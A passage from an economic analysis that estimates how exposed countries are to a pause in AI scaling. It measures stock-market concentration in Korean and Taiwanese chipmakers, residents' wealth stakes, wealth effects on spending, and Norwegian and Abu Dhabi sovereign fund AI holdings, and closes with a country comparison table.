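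| Carmaker | 20% | 20% |
| Retailer | 10% | 20% |
| Combined AI weight | 50% | 20% |
| HHI | 2,600 | 2,600 |

Both of these invented markets are as concentrated as a market of about four equally sized companies. But AI companies make up half of market A and only a fifth of market B. The HHI doesn't reflect this difference because it doesn't account for what the companies do.

The same weakness appears in real markets, where the HHI ranks Taiwan as more concentrated than Korea even though Korea's two big chipmakers have a larger combined weight than TSMC. The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics and SK hynix Jump from 39% to 52%* (2026) gives the largest weights in the Kospi 200, an index of 200 large Korean companies, on 13 May. Samsung had 28 per cent, SK Hynix 23.5 per cent and no other company more than 2.64 per cent. The resulting HHI is roughly 1,400, including 1,336 from the two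 chipmakers. In Taiwan, TSMC's weight was about 42 per cent later that month, which alone gives an HHI of more than 1,760.

The combined weight is a better measure of exposure to a pause than the HHI. Samsung and SK Hynix sell similar memory to many of the same customers, so splitting the Korean total between two companies offers little protection if AI orders stop. The HHI is more useful for studying accidents at a single company, such as a factory fire.

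### Index weights in 2026

TSMC made up 45.05 per cent of the Taiwanese market on 24 February, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC accounts for over 10% of Taiex turnover Tuesday* (2026). By June, its share of the TAIEX, Taiwan's benchmark index, was 41.5 per cent, according to a Reuters count in The Star's *How a few AI chip giants warped Asia's stock picking game* (2026). In early December, its share was above 40 per cent, according to 聯合新聞網's *外資對台積電冷到21年低點 持股降至68% ADR溢價縮水 回流契機浮現？*.

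TSMC's share of the Taiwanese market fell between 24 February and 2 June because its share price rose 21 per cent while the rest of the market gained about 41 per cent. Many of the other companies also sell AI hardware, so the decline does not mean that the market came to depend less on AI. Taiwan's central bank calculated that electronics companies made up about 70 per cent of the market at the end of 2024, when TSMC made up 38 per cent. Counting only TSMC leaves out server assemblers and chip packagers, but the electronics total also includes makers of ordinary consumer parts.

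In the United States, the "Magnificent Seven" (Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Nvidia, Meta and Tesla) made up about a third of the S&P 500 in June, according to The Star. The group is a convenient but poor list of AI-dependent companies. It includes Apple, which earns most of its money from phones, and Tesla, which earns most of its money from cars, but leaves out AI-dependent companies like Broadcom, Micron and Oracle.

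ASML's weight in the AEX, the main Dutch index, is a misleading measure of concentration because the index caps each company's weight whenever its operator resets the weights. A better measure is ASML's market value divided by the total market value of all Dutch listed companies. The numerator should also include ASM International and BE Semiconductor, two smaller Dutch makers of chip equipment.

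South Korea's figures changed the most over the year.

| Date in 2026 | Index | What the figure counts | Combined weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 January | Kospi | Samsung and SK Hynix common shares | 35.2% |
| 27 May | Kospi | The same | 50.4% |
| 27 May | Kospi | The same, plus Samsung preferred shares and SK Square | 55.2% |
| 2 June | Kospi | Samsung and SK Hynix common shares | 52.5% |
| Early June | Kospi | Reuters count | 55% |
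| 29 June | Kospi | Wall Street Journal count | 60% |
| 18 November | Kospi 200 | A fund that tracks the index | 57.7% |
| 4 December | Kospi | Common shares, estimated | About 47% |

The figures for 2 January and 2 June come from the Korea Exchange, as reported in Financial News' *Semiconductor Rally Shows No Signs of Slowing* (2026). Between those dates, the two companies' combined value tripled from 1,254 trillion won to 3,790 trillion.

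Definitions explain some of the other differences. Samsung's preferred shares, which usually carry no vote, trade separately from its common shares. SK Square is a holding company that owns 20.5 per cent of SK Hynix. The weight measured on a single day was 4.8 points higher with both included, according to 김's *삼전닉스, 코스피 비중 사상 첫 50% 돌파*. A wider definition may also explain the Reuters figure and the Wall Street Journal's 60 per cent, which appeared in Hindustan Times' *Korea’s Chips Rally Is Driving Its Stock Market Into a Danger Zone*. The companies' market values at the time suggest about 54 per cent for common shares alone.

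SK Square should be included in measures of concentration, because its share price follows SK Hynix's, but not in measures of wealth, because including it would count part of SK Hynix twice.

Measured concentration depends just as much on the choice of index. In November the two chipmakers made up 57.7 per cent of a Kospi 200 fund, according to *ETF에 돈 몰릴수록 ‘삼전닉스’ 더 산다?* (송, 2026). A week later their share of the full Kospi was "nearly half", according to *KOSPI sinks 6% as chip outlook, US tariff concerns weigh* (The Korea Times, 2026). The Kospi 200 leaves out hundreds of smaller companies and counts only freely traded shares. Taiwan has a similar gap. TSMC's weight in the MSCI Taiwan Index, which many foreign funds follow, was 54.29 per cent in November, according to *MSCI raises Taiwan’s weight in three key indexes* (UA.News).

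The December figure is an estimate from share prices. The prices and market values in 아시아경제's *삼성전자·SK하이닉스, 코스피 시총 비중 첫 40% 돌파* (2026) imply that Samsung had about 5.92 billion common shares in March and SK Hynix had 713 million. At the closing prices in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Kospi tumbles 5% to end 6-day winning streak*, those shares were worth about 2,010 trillion won on 4 December. The estimate does not account for any shares issued or cancelled since March, and it assumes the whole market's value has moved in line with the Kospi since June.

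### From concentration to residents' wealth

Two countries can have the same concentration but very different amounts at stake. Suppose AI companies make up half of the stock market in both. In the first country, the market is worth 20 per cent of GDP and residents own 90 per cent of the AI shares, so their stake is 9 per cent of GDP. In the second, the market is worth 300 per cent of GDP and residents own 40 per cent of the AI shares, so their stake is 60 per cent of GDP.

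Concentration can also rise without anyone gaining from AI. If AI companies are worth a combined $50 billion, all other companies are worth the same, and the others then lose half their value, the AI weight rises from 50 to 67 per cent. A similar effect added to Korea's figure, since 555 of the 947 stocks in the Kospi fell between January and 2 June while the index more than doubled.

A short formula corrects for the size of the market and for foreign ownership:

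Residents' stake as a share of GDP = V ÷ Y × h

- V is the market value of the AI-dependent companies.
- Y is GDP.
- h is the fraction of those companies' shares that residents own.

For Korea, V was 3,790 trillion won on 2 June. TheGDP figure used for the export indicator, a rounded guess of $2.1 trillion, is about 2,900 trillion won at roughly 1,400 won to the dollar. Foreigners held 46.38 per cent of Samsung and 49.59 per cent of SK Hynix on 8 October, according to 세계일보's *삼전 외국인 지분 46%대… 금융위기 수준 급락* (2026), so residents held about 52 per cent of the two combined. The table uses this resident share for both Korean dates.

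Taipei Times' *Stock market overtakes India, now fifth-largest* (2026) puts the total value of Taiwan's stock market at $4.95 trillion in late May and its GDP at $977 billion. TSMC made up about 42 per cent of the market, or about $2.1 trillion. Foreigners held 70.38 per cent of TSMC on 2 June, according to 聯合新聞網's *獨家／外資台股市值占比驚見49.99%壓線 後市挑戰「外資過半」新時代*, and about 68 per cent in early December. TSMC's share price was up by about half for the year both times, so the table uses the same market value for both.

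| | Korea, 2 June | Korea, 4 December | Taiwan, late May to early June | Taiwan, early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V ÷ Y: AI companies' value | 131% of GDP | 69% of GDP | 213% of GDP | 213% of GDP |
| h: residents' share | 52% | 52% | 30% | 32% |
| Residents' stake | 68% of GDP | 36% of GDP | 63% of GDP | 68% of GDP |

Relative to GDP, Koreans had slightly more at stake than the Taiwanese in June, even though TSMC was worth far more compared with Taiwan's economy than the two Korean companies were compared with Korea's. By December, the Taiwanese had almost twice as much at stake as Koreans.

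The ownership figure has to cover the AI companies themselves, not the whole stock market. Foreigners held only 34 per cent of the Korean market at the end of October, according to The Korea Times' *Foreigners continue to offload Korean stocks in Oct* (2026). Using that figure would put residents' stake in December at 46 per cent of GDP instead of 36. The market-wide figure can also rise while foreigners are selling. KBS World's *外国投资者今年前10个月净卖出韩国股票近240万亿韩元 是去年的20多倍* (2026) reports that foreigners sold a net 240 trillion won of Korean shares in the first ten months of 2026, yet their share of the market rose from 30.8 to 34.0 per cent because the shares they kept had gained more than the rest of the market.

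Taiwan's result depends heavily on which companies the analyst includes. Foreigners own most of TSMC, but the June figures imply that residents own about two-thirds of the rest of the market. If half of the rest of the market depended on AI, roughly in line with the central bank's figures for electronics, residents' stake would rise from 63 to about 160 per cent of GDP, and the smaller companies would account for more of it than TSMC.

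Each €100 billion of ASML's market value equals about 9 per cent of Dutch GDP. If Dutch residents owned a tenth of the shares, which is only an assumption, each €100 billion would add 0.9 per cent of GDP to their stake.

"Residents" includes households, other companies such as SK Square, and state-owned funds, whose shares the analyst must count only once when adding the next indicator. The formula leaves out Koreans' holdings of US shares, which passed $200 billion, almost 10 per cent of GDP, in October. In one week of November, the ten foreign securities Koreans bought most were all in AI companies or funds with large AI holdings, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Once Wall Street's golden ticket, AI's fading luster is taking a toll*.

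To estimate the loss on this stake, the analyst has to assume how far prices would fall. If a pause cut AI share prices by 40 per cent, residents would lose wealth worth 14 per cent of GDP in Korea and 27 per cent in Taiwan at December's values. Samsung's shares would probably fall by less than SK Hynix's, because Samsung also sells phones and household appliances.

### How share prices reach the economy

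When shares fall, their owners feel poorer and spend less, which economists call the wealth effect. In the United States, an extra dollar of stock wealth raises spending by about four cents, according to Oxford Economics' *US Wealth effects are a major swing factor for the consumer outlook* (2026). Ma (2025) reports five cents, up from less than two in 2010.

Estimates of what this added to the US economy in 2025 differ widely.

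- Bigot and Espic (2026), in *Are stock market valuations fuelling US consumption?*, attribute about half of the year's 2.1 per cent growth in consumption to rising household wealth. Since consumption is nearly 70 per cent of US GDP, that is about 0.7 percentage points of GDP growth.
- Pantheon Macroeconomics, quoted by Fortune (2026), estimates that households gained $3.8 trillion on their Magnificent Seven shares, which added 0.3 points to GDP growth.
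- The French statistics office, INSEE (2026), estimates that wealth effects added only 0.1 points.

The estimates differ partly because they include different things. Bigot and Espic, writing for the Banque de France, count all household wealth, so their figure is too high for AI shares alone, while Pantheon counts only seven companies. Pantheon's estimate implies that households spent about 2.5 cents of each dollar they gained, which is plausible if they take more than a year to fully adjust their spending.

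Bigot and Espic use the most detailed method. They model quarterly consumption growth using income, government transfers, credit, unemployment and share prices, and assume that consumption tends to return to its long-run relationship with income and wealth. The richest 20 per cent of households are modelled separately because they spend less of each extra dollar. Bigot and Espic fitted their model to data from 1990 to 2019, and households may have behaved differently since the pandemic. Share prices also rise when people expect higher wages, so some of the extra spending that accompanies higher share prices might have happened anyway.

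A pause could slow consumption even if share prices merely stopped rising. Econbrowser uses Bigot and Espic's result to estimate that flat household wealth in 2026 would take about one percentage point off US consumption growth and two-thirds of a point off GDP growth. A 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500 between June and December would have kept wealth flat.

The same fall in share prices would do less damage in much of Europe. Shares made up nearly 40 per cent of gross household wealth in the United States in 2025 but only 15 per cent in France, where many of them were in unlisted businesses. In Korea, the fall in the value of residents' shares from 68 to 36 per cent of GDP would cut spending by about 1.3 per cent of GDP at the American rate of four cents per dollar of lost wealth. This estimate is probably too high because companies and pension funds hold many of the shares.

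Tax revenue also depends on the stock market. Capital gains taxes raise more when investors sell at a profit, and taxes on share sales raise more when trading is heavy. Taiwan taxes ordinary share sales at 0.3 per cent. On 24 February, trading on its main board came to NT$862 billion, which would yield up to NT$2.6 billion in tax, although day traders pay a lower rate. In Korea, turnover had fallen 70 per cent from its May peak by October, according to The Standard's *South Korean stock turnover collapses 70pc as foreign funds flee, Bloomberg reports*, so revenue from a tax on sales would have fallen by about the same proportion at an unchanged rate.

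Taxes on company profits are separate and could be larger. In May, analysts expected Samsung and SK Hynix to make a combined operating profit of 594 trillion won in 2026, about a fifth of Korea's GDP. The tax on that profit depends on memory sales, so it falls under export income, and the government would still collect it during a stock-market slump as long as memory orders continued.

A fall in share price affects the company itself when it needs to raise money by selling shares. SK Hynix has explored selling new shares in the United States to pay for more AI chip capacity, according to International Business Times' *5 Top KOSPI Stocks Investors Are Watching Right Now in 2026* (2026). At early July's price of about 2.5 million won, it could have raised 25 trillion won by selling 10 million shares. At December's price, it would need to sell 20 million shares to raise the same amount, which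 would dilute existing shareholders twice as much. The effect is weaker for companies that can pay for new factories out of profits, as both Korean chipmakers largely can during a memory boom.

### The Kospi's rise and fall

An analyst can recalculate residents' stake every trading day, whereas trade figures come out monthly and growth figures quarterly. However, the estimate can halve within months.

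The Kospi ended 2025 at 4,214 and reached a record close of 9,115 on 22 June, as Jun (2026) reports in *SK hynix overtakes Samsung in market value amid AI-driven chip boom*. It had fallen to 7,081 by 23 September, and on 17 November it closed below 5,000 for the first time in more than nine months. On 25 November it closed at 4,698, down almost half from its June peak, before recovering to 5,242 on 4 December.

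Korea's chip sales continued to grow rapidly throughout, but investors were looking further ahead. Chip exports in November were worth 264.9 per cent more than a year earlier, according to The Korea Times' *KOSPI extends 4-day winning streak as strong chip exports lift investor sentiment* (2026). Goldman Sachs, however, expected the shortage of working memory to shrink from 5.1 per cent in 2027 to 1.2 per cent in 2028, and memory prices to fall by about 20 per cent that year. Morgan Stanley warned of a "2028 profit cliff" as new factories open.

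Other causes were specific to the Korean market. *삼전·하닉 쏠림에 흔들린 韓증시…급락장에 반대매매 300억 터졌다* (이, 2026) quotes a researcher at the Korea Capital Market Institute who blamed the market's unusual volatility on the weight of the two chipmakers and on clashes between groups of investors buying and selling at once. Many Koreans had also borrowed to buy chip shares, and falling prices forced some of them to sell. By early October the Kospi had lost more than a fifth of its value since the middle of the year, while Taiwan's market was still setting records. By the end of November, Taiwan's TAIEX index was about 18 per cent below its peak.

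Government support also affects share prices. State-backed buying and limits on short selling have helped hold up TSMC's shares, and hopes for a larger stabilisation fund lifted the Kospi by 6.2 per cent on 30 November, according to International Business Times' *KOSPI Soars 6.2% To 5,221 As Foreign Investors Pour In Trillions*.

The combined weight reflects little of this movement. Between 2 June and 4 December it fell only from 52.5 to about 47 per cent, because other Korean shares fell too, while residents' stake dropped by almost half. Part of that drop is a real reduction in exposure, because a future pause cannot destroy wealth that Koreans have already lost. But prices may recover before any pause begins, so an average over the past twelve months is safer than a single day's value. The dates must also match across countries. An analyst who compared Korea in June with Taiwan in December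 would find both at 68 per cent of GDP and miss the gap that had opened between them.

Share prices also reflect how likely investors think a pause is. Suppose a company would be worth $100 billion if scaling continued and $40 billion if it stopped. If investors see a 25 per cent chance of a pause, the company trades at $85 billion, and announcing a pause would cost shareholders $45 billion rather than $60 billion. As a pause becomes more likely, this measured loss shrinks, even though the total cost to shareholders is still $60 billion.

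## Sovereign fund holdings of AI assets

A government can own a large part of the AI industry even if no AI company is listed on its national stock exchange. Norway's oil fund owns on average 1.5 per cent of every listed company in the world, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Press conference 12 August* (2026). Its largest holding, in Nvidia, was worth NOK 612 billion, or $62 billion, at the end of June.

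### Building the indicator

Calculating the sovereign fund indicator takes five steps:

1. List every fund the state owns, including those of regional governments.
2. Record what each fund holds on one date, and keep the year's purchases separate.
3. Decide which holdings depend on AI.
4. Where a fund owns part of another fund, count only the AI-dependent part of that stake.
5. Divide the total by GDP, and then by a year of government spending.

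Small funds rarely change a country's measured exposure. Norway, for example, has a domestic fund, the Government Pension Fund Norway, as well as its oil fund, the Government Pension Fund Global. Projections in the Norwegian government's *Fiscal policy in 2026* imply that the domestic fund was worth about NOK 410 billion at the start of that year, or 2 per cent of the two funds combined.

Sector labels are a poor guide to which holdings depend on AI, so it is safer to choose companies by name. According to *Geopolitical risk and concentration risk in the equity index* (2026), a letter from Norges Bank, the central bank that manages Norway's oil fund, investors also price companies outside the technology sector on the benefits they expect from AI. Amazon usually counts as a retailer. Norges Bank Investment Management's *First half 2026* (2026) reports that the telecommunications sector earned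 the fund NOK 186 billion and that Samsung alone earned it NOK 138 billion, so Samsung seems to count as a telecommunications company.

The analyst also has to decide how much of the supply chain to count. The International Forum of Sovereign Wealth Funds' annual review (IFSWF, 2026) includes power generation and energy networks in the infrastructure that AI needs. But a power company also sells to households, so only the part of its value that comes from data centres belongs in the total.

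Looking through stakes in other funds to the assets those funds hold matters most for states that invest through private-equity managers. If a state owns $10 billion of a private fund that has 30 per cent of its money in AI data centres, $3 billion counts as AI assets. Norway's oil fund has only about NOK 12 billion under the heading "international fund", so looking through these stakes hardly changes its total AI holdings.

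### Purchases and holdings

The best-known figures on state investment in AI measure purchases. Global SWF, a firm that tracks state-owned investors, estimates that they put $66 billion into AI and digitalisation in 2025. Gulf News' *Sovereign wealth funds pour $66 billion into AI* lists the largest Middle Eastern investors as Mubadala of Abu Dhabi with $12.9 billion, the Kuwait Investment Authority with $6 billion and the Qatar Investment Authority with $4 billion.

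These numbers are a poor measure of exposure. They combine AI with other digital investments, and they leave out the funds' sales, their purchases from earlier years, and any rise in the value of those purchases.

A ranking by purchases can be misleading, as Norway's oil fund shows. The fund sold NOK 18.9 billion more in shares than it bought in 2025, according to the cash-flow statement in Norges Bank Investment Management's *Government Pension Fund Global Half-year report 2026* (2026). Yet at the end of that year it held technology shares worth NOK 4,323 billion (about $430 billion), more than six times Global SWF's total for all the world's state-owned investors. In the first half of 2026, the fund's net share purchases were only NOK 12.6 billion, while the value of its technology shares rose by NOK 965 billion.

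Purchases are still useful for judging a government's intentions. Mubadala's managers chose to invest in AI, whereas Norway's fund follows a broad market index and gained most of its exposure because prices rose.

### Norway

Norway's oil fund publishes all its holdings twice a year. At the end of June 2026 it was worth NOK 22,683 billion, and twelve of its fifteen largest shareholdings were in companies that depend heavily on AI.

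| Chips and chipmaking equipment | NOK billion | Cloud services and AI models | NOK billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 612 | Alphabet | 499 |
| TSMC | about 335 | Microsoft | 347 |
| Broadcom | 232 | Amazon | 315 |
| Samsung | 223 | Meta | 169 |
| ASML | 175 | | |
| SK Hynix | 174 | | |
| Micron | 161 | | |
| AMD | 122 | | |
| Total | 2,034 | Total | 1,330 |

The TSMC figure is converted from the $34 billion reported by Fouche (2026) in *Norway wealth fund posts record $184 billion profit*. The list leaves out three of the fifteen companies: Apple, Tesla and the drug company Eli Lilly.

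Norwegian officials usually compare the fund with the GDP of "mainland Norway", which excludes oil, gas and international shipping. *The Revised National Budget* (Norwegian government, 2026) puts this year's spending from the fund at 12.6 per cent of mainland GDP. Since that spending is about NOK 580 billion, mainland GDP is about NOK 4,600 billion. Government spending outside the oil sector is NOK 2,165 billion.

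| What counts as AI-dependent | NOK billion | Share of the fund | Share of mainland GDP | Share of a year's government spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight chip and equipment companies | 2,034 | 9% | 44% | 94% |
| The same, plus four cloud and model companies | 3,364 | 15% | 73% | 155% |
| The whole technology sector | 5,288 | 23% | 115% | 244% |

The twelve-company figure is the most useful of the three, but it has errors in both directions. It omits any bonds the AI companies issued, as well as smaller holdings such as Intel and the equipment maker Lam Research, which together earned the fund NOK 97 billion in six months. It also counts the full value of the fund's holdings in Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, which earn a great deal from advertising, office software and shopping. Counting half the value of these four holdings would lower the result from 73 to 59 per cent of mainland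 GDP.

Total GDP is the better measure for comparing Norway with other countries. If Norway's total GDP is a fifth larger than its mainland GDP, the twelve holdings are worth about 61 per cent of total GDP. That is close to the figure for Taiwan, whose residents owned TSMC shares worth 63 per cent of Taiwanese GDP in June. The fund invests only abroad, so its shares are not counted again in the figures for Norway's own stock market.

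Published percentages can use different denominators. Fouche reports that the fund's chief executive, Nicolai Tangen, said its ten largest companies make up 20 per cent of its value. In the published holdings, those companies make up 15 per cent of the whole fund and 21 per cent of its share portfolio, so Tangen was probably referring to the share portfolio.

The June figures are already out of date. Samsung and SK Hynix have since lost roughly half their value, which would reduce the total by about NOK 200 billion, or 4 per cent of mainland GDP, if the fund kept its shares. Money.pl's *Wyparowało 160 mld dol. Norweski fundusz stracił 8 proc. wartości* (2026) reports that the whole fund lost 8 per cent of its value in the little over four months to early November, mainly because of American companies.

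Currency movements can look like investment losses. The value of Norway's sovereign fund fell by NOK 670 billion in the third quarter, but Habertürk's *Norveç Varlık Fonu 30 milyar dolar kaybetti* (2026) reports that its investments lost only NOK 278 billion. Bonds caused that loss, while shares gained 0.5 per cent. Most of the remaining fall came from a stronger krone, which reduces the fund's value in kroner without reducing the foreign goods it could buy. In several past crises the krone weakened, which made losses look smaller in kroner.

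### The fund's test of an AI crash

Norges Bank Investment Management's *Stress testing* estimates how much the fund would lose if AI shares collapsed. Its "AI correction" scenario assumes that spending on AI fails to raise productivity. Investors then expect lower profits and demand a higher return for holding any shares. Central banks respond by cutting interest rates, which raises the value of bonds.

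The managers first translate this story into changes in dividend growth, interest rates, inflation expectations and the extra return investors demand for risk. They then estimate how sensitive each type of asset is to those changes and compare the resulting prices with current ones. The results apply to the fund as it stood at the end of 2025.

| | Value, NOK billion | Change | Gain or loss, NOK billion |
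|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 14,844 | −53% | −7,888 |
| Bonds | 5,655 | +10% | +582 |
| Property and infrastructure | 853 | −16% | −133 |
| Whole fund, including cash and currency positions | 21,286 | −35% | −7,439 |

The loss equals about 160 per cent of mainland GDP. It is larger than the 30 per cent the fund's current portfolio would lose in a repeat of the 2008 financial crisis.

The 2024 version of the test gave a loss of only 18 per cent. DW quoted a specialist using that figure in the summer of 2026, after the managers had replaced it. The newer test is more severe because AI spending and market concentration had increased.

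Most of the loss in the stress test comes from companies that do not appear in the table of AI holdings. Even if the twelve AI companies lost 80 per cent of their June value, the fund's other shares would have to fall by 46 per cent for its shares as a whole to lose 53 per cent. A holdings indicator leaves out this spillover. If the twelve companies fell by 40 per cent and nothing else changed, the fund would lose NOK 1,346 billion, or 29 per cent of mainland GDP. Applying the stress test's 35 per cent loss to the fund's June value gives NOK 7,939 billion, almost six times as much.

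A pause in training would probably do less damage than the stress test implies. In the scenario, investors learn that AI is not profitable, whereas existing models would keep earning money during a pause. A permanent cap on computing power might be closer to the scenario than a pause. The 35 per cent figure is best used as a severe case, alongside the direct loss on AI shares.

### Abu Dhabi

Abu Dhabi, the richest emirate in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), invests in AI through several state-controlled companies. Mubadala buys whole companies, private stakes and listed shares. In 2024 it helped found MGX, which specialises in AI and has invested in OpenAI and xAI. The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority (ADIA), a larger and older fund, spreads its money across world markets.

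Global SWF's figure for Mubadala's purchases allows only a rough estimate of the fund's holdings. The table's figure for Abu Dhabi's GDP, $350 billion, is a rounded guess.

| Case | Assumptions | AI assets | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Half of Mubadala's 2025 AI and digital purchases were AI, and it owned nothing older | $6 billion | 2% |
| High | Three years of purchases at the 2025 rate, all of them AI, have doubled in value | $77 billion | 22% |
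| High, plus ADIA | ADIA is worth $1 trillion and has 15% in AI, like Norway's fund | $227 billion | 65% |

The range is so wide that Abu Dhabi could be barely exposed or as exposed as Norway. Narrowing it would take at least four more numbers:

- the current value of MGX's investments
- Mubadala's share of MGX, so that the analyst counts each asset once
- the AI part of Mubadala's "digitalisation" spending
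- ADIA's total value, which ADIA does not publish

Gulf News gives no separate figure for MGX, and some of MGX's deals may already be counted in Mubadala's $12.9 billion. Mubadala's annual accounts are the best place to start. Valuing the private stakes is harder because the latest price may come from a funding round many months ago.

The range also depends on the choice between Abu Dhabi's GDP and the UAE's. Abu Dhabi owns these funds, but the UAE takes part in international negotiations. The UAE's GDP is about 60 per cent larger than Abu Dhabi's, so using it would lower the top of the range from 65 to about 40 per cent.

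### Doubtful cases

Public pension funds should be listed separately from funds such as Norway's oil fund, whose money is not promised to future pensioners in the same way. South Korea's National Pension Service invests workers' contributions, and Nvidia has been among its largest American holdings. A loss on those shares would eventually mean higher contributions, lower pensions or help from the government, so the state still has a stake in them.

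Pension funds can also cause double counting. If the National Pension Service owned 7 per cent of Samsung and SK Hynix, its shares would have been worth about 141 trillion won in early December, or 5 per cent of Korea's GDP. The stock-market indicator already counts that 5 per cent as part of residents' stake, so only the service's foreign holdings, such as Nvidia, add to the measured exposure.

Including pension funds can change the ranking of countries. In Global SWF's wider category of state-owned investors, the United States ranks first with $13.2 trillion, ahead of China with $8.2 trillion and the UAE with $2.9 trillion. The American total is presumably mostly pension money for public employees, since the federal government has no large sovereign fund.

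Pledges need different treatment from assets. If a fund has invested $10 billion in data centres and promised another $40 billion over five years, a pause in AI scaling tomorrow would threaten the $10 billion, but the fund could still invest the $40 billion elsewhere. If the pledge is a binding contract, though, the fund may have to pay even after the project has lost value. It is often unclear from announcements whether a pledge is binding, so the analyst should exclude it unless the fund has signed a firm commitment.

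An analyst can count the same loss twice when a state fund owns a domestic data centre, just as with a chipmaker's profits and share price. Suppose the data centre is worth $5 billion because investors expect it to earn $500 million a year. If a pause permanently halved those earnings, the analyst should count either the fund's $2.5 billion loss of wealth or the lost $250 million a year, but not both. Wages at the site count as domestic activity in either case.

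### How a loss reaches citizens

Norway's fund affects citizens mainly through the government budget. The spending guideline is based on the fund's expected return after inflation, which the government estimates at 3 per cent a year. In normal times the government aims to spend less than that, to leave room for extra spending in a recession. For 2027 it has proposed using NOK 608.4 billion, or 2.7 per cent of the fund (Solsvik and Wagner, *Norwegische Regierung will mehr Geld aus Staatsfonds entnehmen*, 2026). Parliament is due to vote on the budget on 7 December, and MojaNorwegia's *Budget 2027* (2026) reports that the details may still change.

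Multiplying a fund loss by 2.7 per cent shows roughly how much less the government could spend each year.

| | Twelve AI companies fall by 40% | Fund's "AI correction" scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of fund value | NOK 1,346 billion | NOK 7,939 billion |
| Lower spending per year | NOK 36 billion | NOK 214 billion |
| Share of government spending | 1.7% | 9.9% |
| Share of mainland GDP | 0.8% | 4.7% |

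The government's guideline spreads the adjustment to a large fall in the fund's value over several years, so that funding for schools and hospitals does not follow short-term changes in share prices. Over five years, the severe case would mean cutting about NOK 43 billion more each year, or 2 per cent of government spending. New oil and gas income would replace part of the loss, and a recovery in share prices could make some of the cuts unnecessary.

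This calculation also puts fund wealth in the same units as export income. If all twelve AI companies became worthless, Norway's government would have about NOK 91 billion less to spend each year, or 2 per cent of mainland GDP. Korea's income from AI exports is about 12 per cent of GDP a year. Comparing Norway's 73 per cent with Korea's 12 would therefore rank the two countries in the wrong order.

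Norway is more vulnerable to a fall in its sovereign fund than it used to be, because the share of the government budget that the fund pays for rose from 21.5 per cent in 2024 to 26.8 per cent in the 2026 proposal. The government warned in its revised budget that the fund's value could fall suddenly and by a large amount (Norwegian government, 2026). For funds without a published spending rule, the analyst has to assume a withdrawal rate, which makes the Abu Dhabi estimate even more uncertain.

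### Fund wealth as a political interest

A domestic AI industry would probably influence a government more than foreign shares of the same value. Suppose one country's fund owns NOK 1,000 billion of foreign AI shares, and another country has a domestic AI industry worth the same amount. An annual withdrawal of 2.7 per cent from the fund adds NOK 27 billion to the first country's budget. The second country's industry might pay NOK 60 billion in wages and NOK 20 billion in taxes each year, in addition to its profits. If a pause halved all these amounts, the first country would gradually cut NOK 13.5 billion from its annual budget. The second would soon lose NOK 40 billion a year in wages and taxes, much of it in a few towns.

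The people who lost their jobs in those towns would know why, and their employers and unions could lobby against the pause. Few Norwegian jobs depend on the fund's 1.28 per cent stake in Nvidia. Norway's loss would be spread across the whole population and hard to separate from the effects of changes in oil prices, interest rates and the krone.

Norwegian leaders expect the country's sovereign fund to suffer large losses from time to time. NTB's *Tangen* reports that Tangen asked an audience in August to prepare for a steep fall or, at worst, the loss of the entire fund. He worries that a single event can now damage many of the fund's companies at once. *Frykter ikke boblesprekk* (Nag and Gjerde, 2026) reports that the finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, said in June that a fall in AI shares would hit Norway hard but that the fund had to take part in both the rises and the falls. Three months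 later, Norway launched the Call for Control with Finland.

Norway's government could not easily sell the fund's AI holdings before supporting a pause in AI scaling. In iG's *Maior fundo soberano do mundo alerta contra bolha da IA no mercado* (2026), the finance professor Karin Thorburn says the managers have almost no room to depart from the index or protect the fund against a fall. Parliament would have to change the strategy, which normally takes years. In its 2026 letter, Norges Bank advised against limits on single companies or sectors, partly because past limits would have reduced returns. It also warned that the fund is too large to sell its holdings quickly in a crisis.

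The fund's political weight arguably deserves more attention. It pays for more than a quarter of government spending, so a loss as large as the one in the stress test would affect many more voters than the closure of a chip plant. A finance ministry might object to a pause in AI scaling long before the public noticed any spending cuts.

Abu Dhabi's funds may also carry more political weight than Norway's, although the UAE supported the Call for Control too. Mubadala and MGX choose their AI investments deliberately, and Abu Dhabi uses its state companies to build new industries at home. A pause could threaten those plans as well as the value of the shares, so $10 billion held by MGX may matter more to its government than $10 billion of index shares does to Norway's.

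## Combining the indicators into a country comparison

Few countries have usable figures for all four indicators. In the table below, a missing value is unknown, which is different from zero.

| Economy | AI investment's share of GDP growth | Chip and computing exports, share of GDP | AI companies' weight in the stock market | Sovereign fund AI assets, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 35% (2026 Q1) | Missing | Over 35% (October 2026) | Missing |
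| China | Missing | 5% gross (2026) | Missing | Missing |
| Taiwan | Missing | 67% gross, 22% value added (2026) | Over 40% (December 2026) | Missing |
| South Korea | Missing | 20% gross, 12% value added (2026) | About 47% (December 2026) | Missing |
| Japan | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Netherlands | Missing | Missing (ASML's sales alone: 2.5%, 2024) | Missing | Missing |
| Singapore | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
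| Norway | Missing | Missing | Missing | About 61% (June 2026) |
| United Arab Emirates | Not meaningful (2026) | Missing | Missing | 1–40% (2025) |
| Germany | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |

The gross export figures come from a Bank of America report described in Globes' *ה-AI מזניק את אסיה, אך המרוויחות הגדולות עלולות לשלם את המחיר*. The American stock-market figure covers the Magnificent Seven and comes from the IMF, as reported in NOWnews' *全球經濟靠「AI一條腿」！IMF警告崩盤恐重創股市 台灣曝險受矚* (2026).

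AI's share of growth is not meaningful for the UAE this year, because the IMF expects the war in the Gulf to shrink the country's GDP by 3.9 per cent (The Straits Times, *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth*, 2026).

Three-quarters of the entries are missing, but official data could probably fill many of them. For example, Japanese and Singaporean trade statistics could fill gaps in the export column. South Korea's first entry is probably small, since Moody's puts AI-related spending there at only 0.4 per cent of GDP, according to Fortune (2026). The same article reports that Korea's new state fund plans to invest 5.7 per cent of GDP over five years in AI, chips and other high-tech industries. The last column excludes this figure because it is planned investment, not a current holding.

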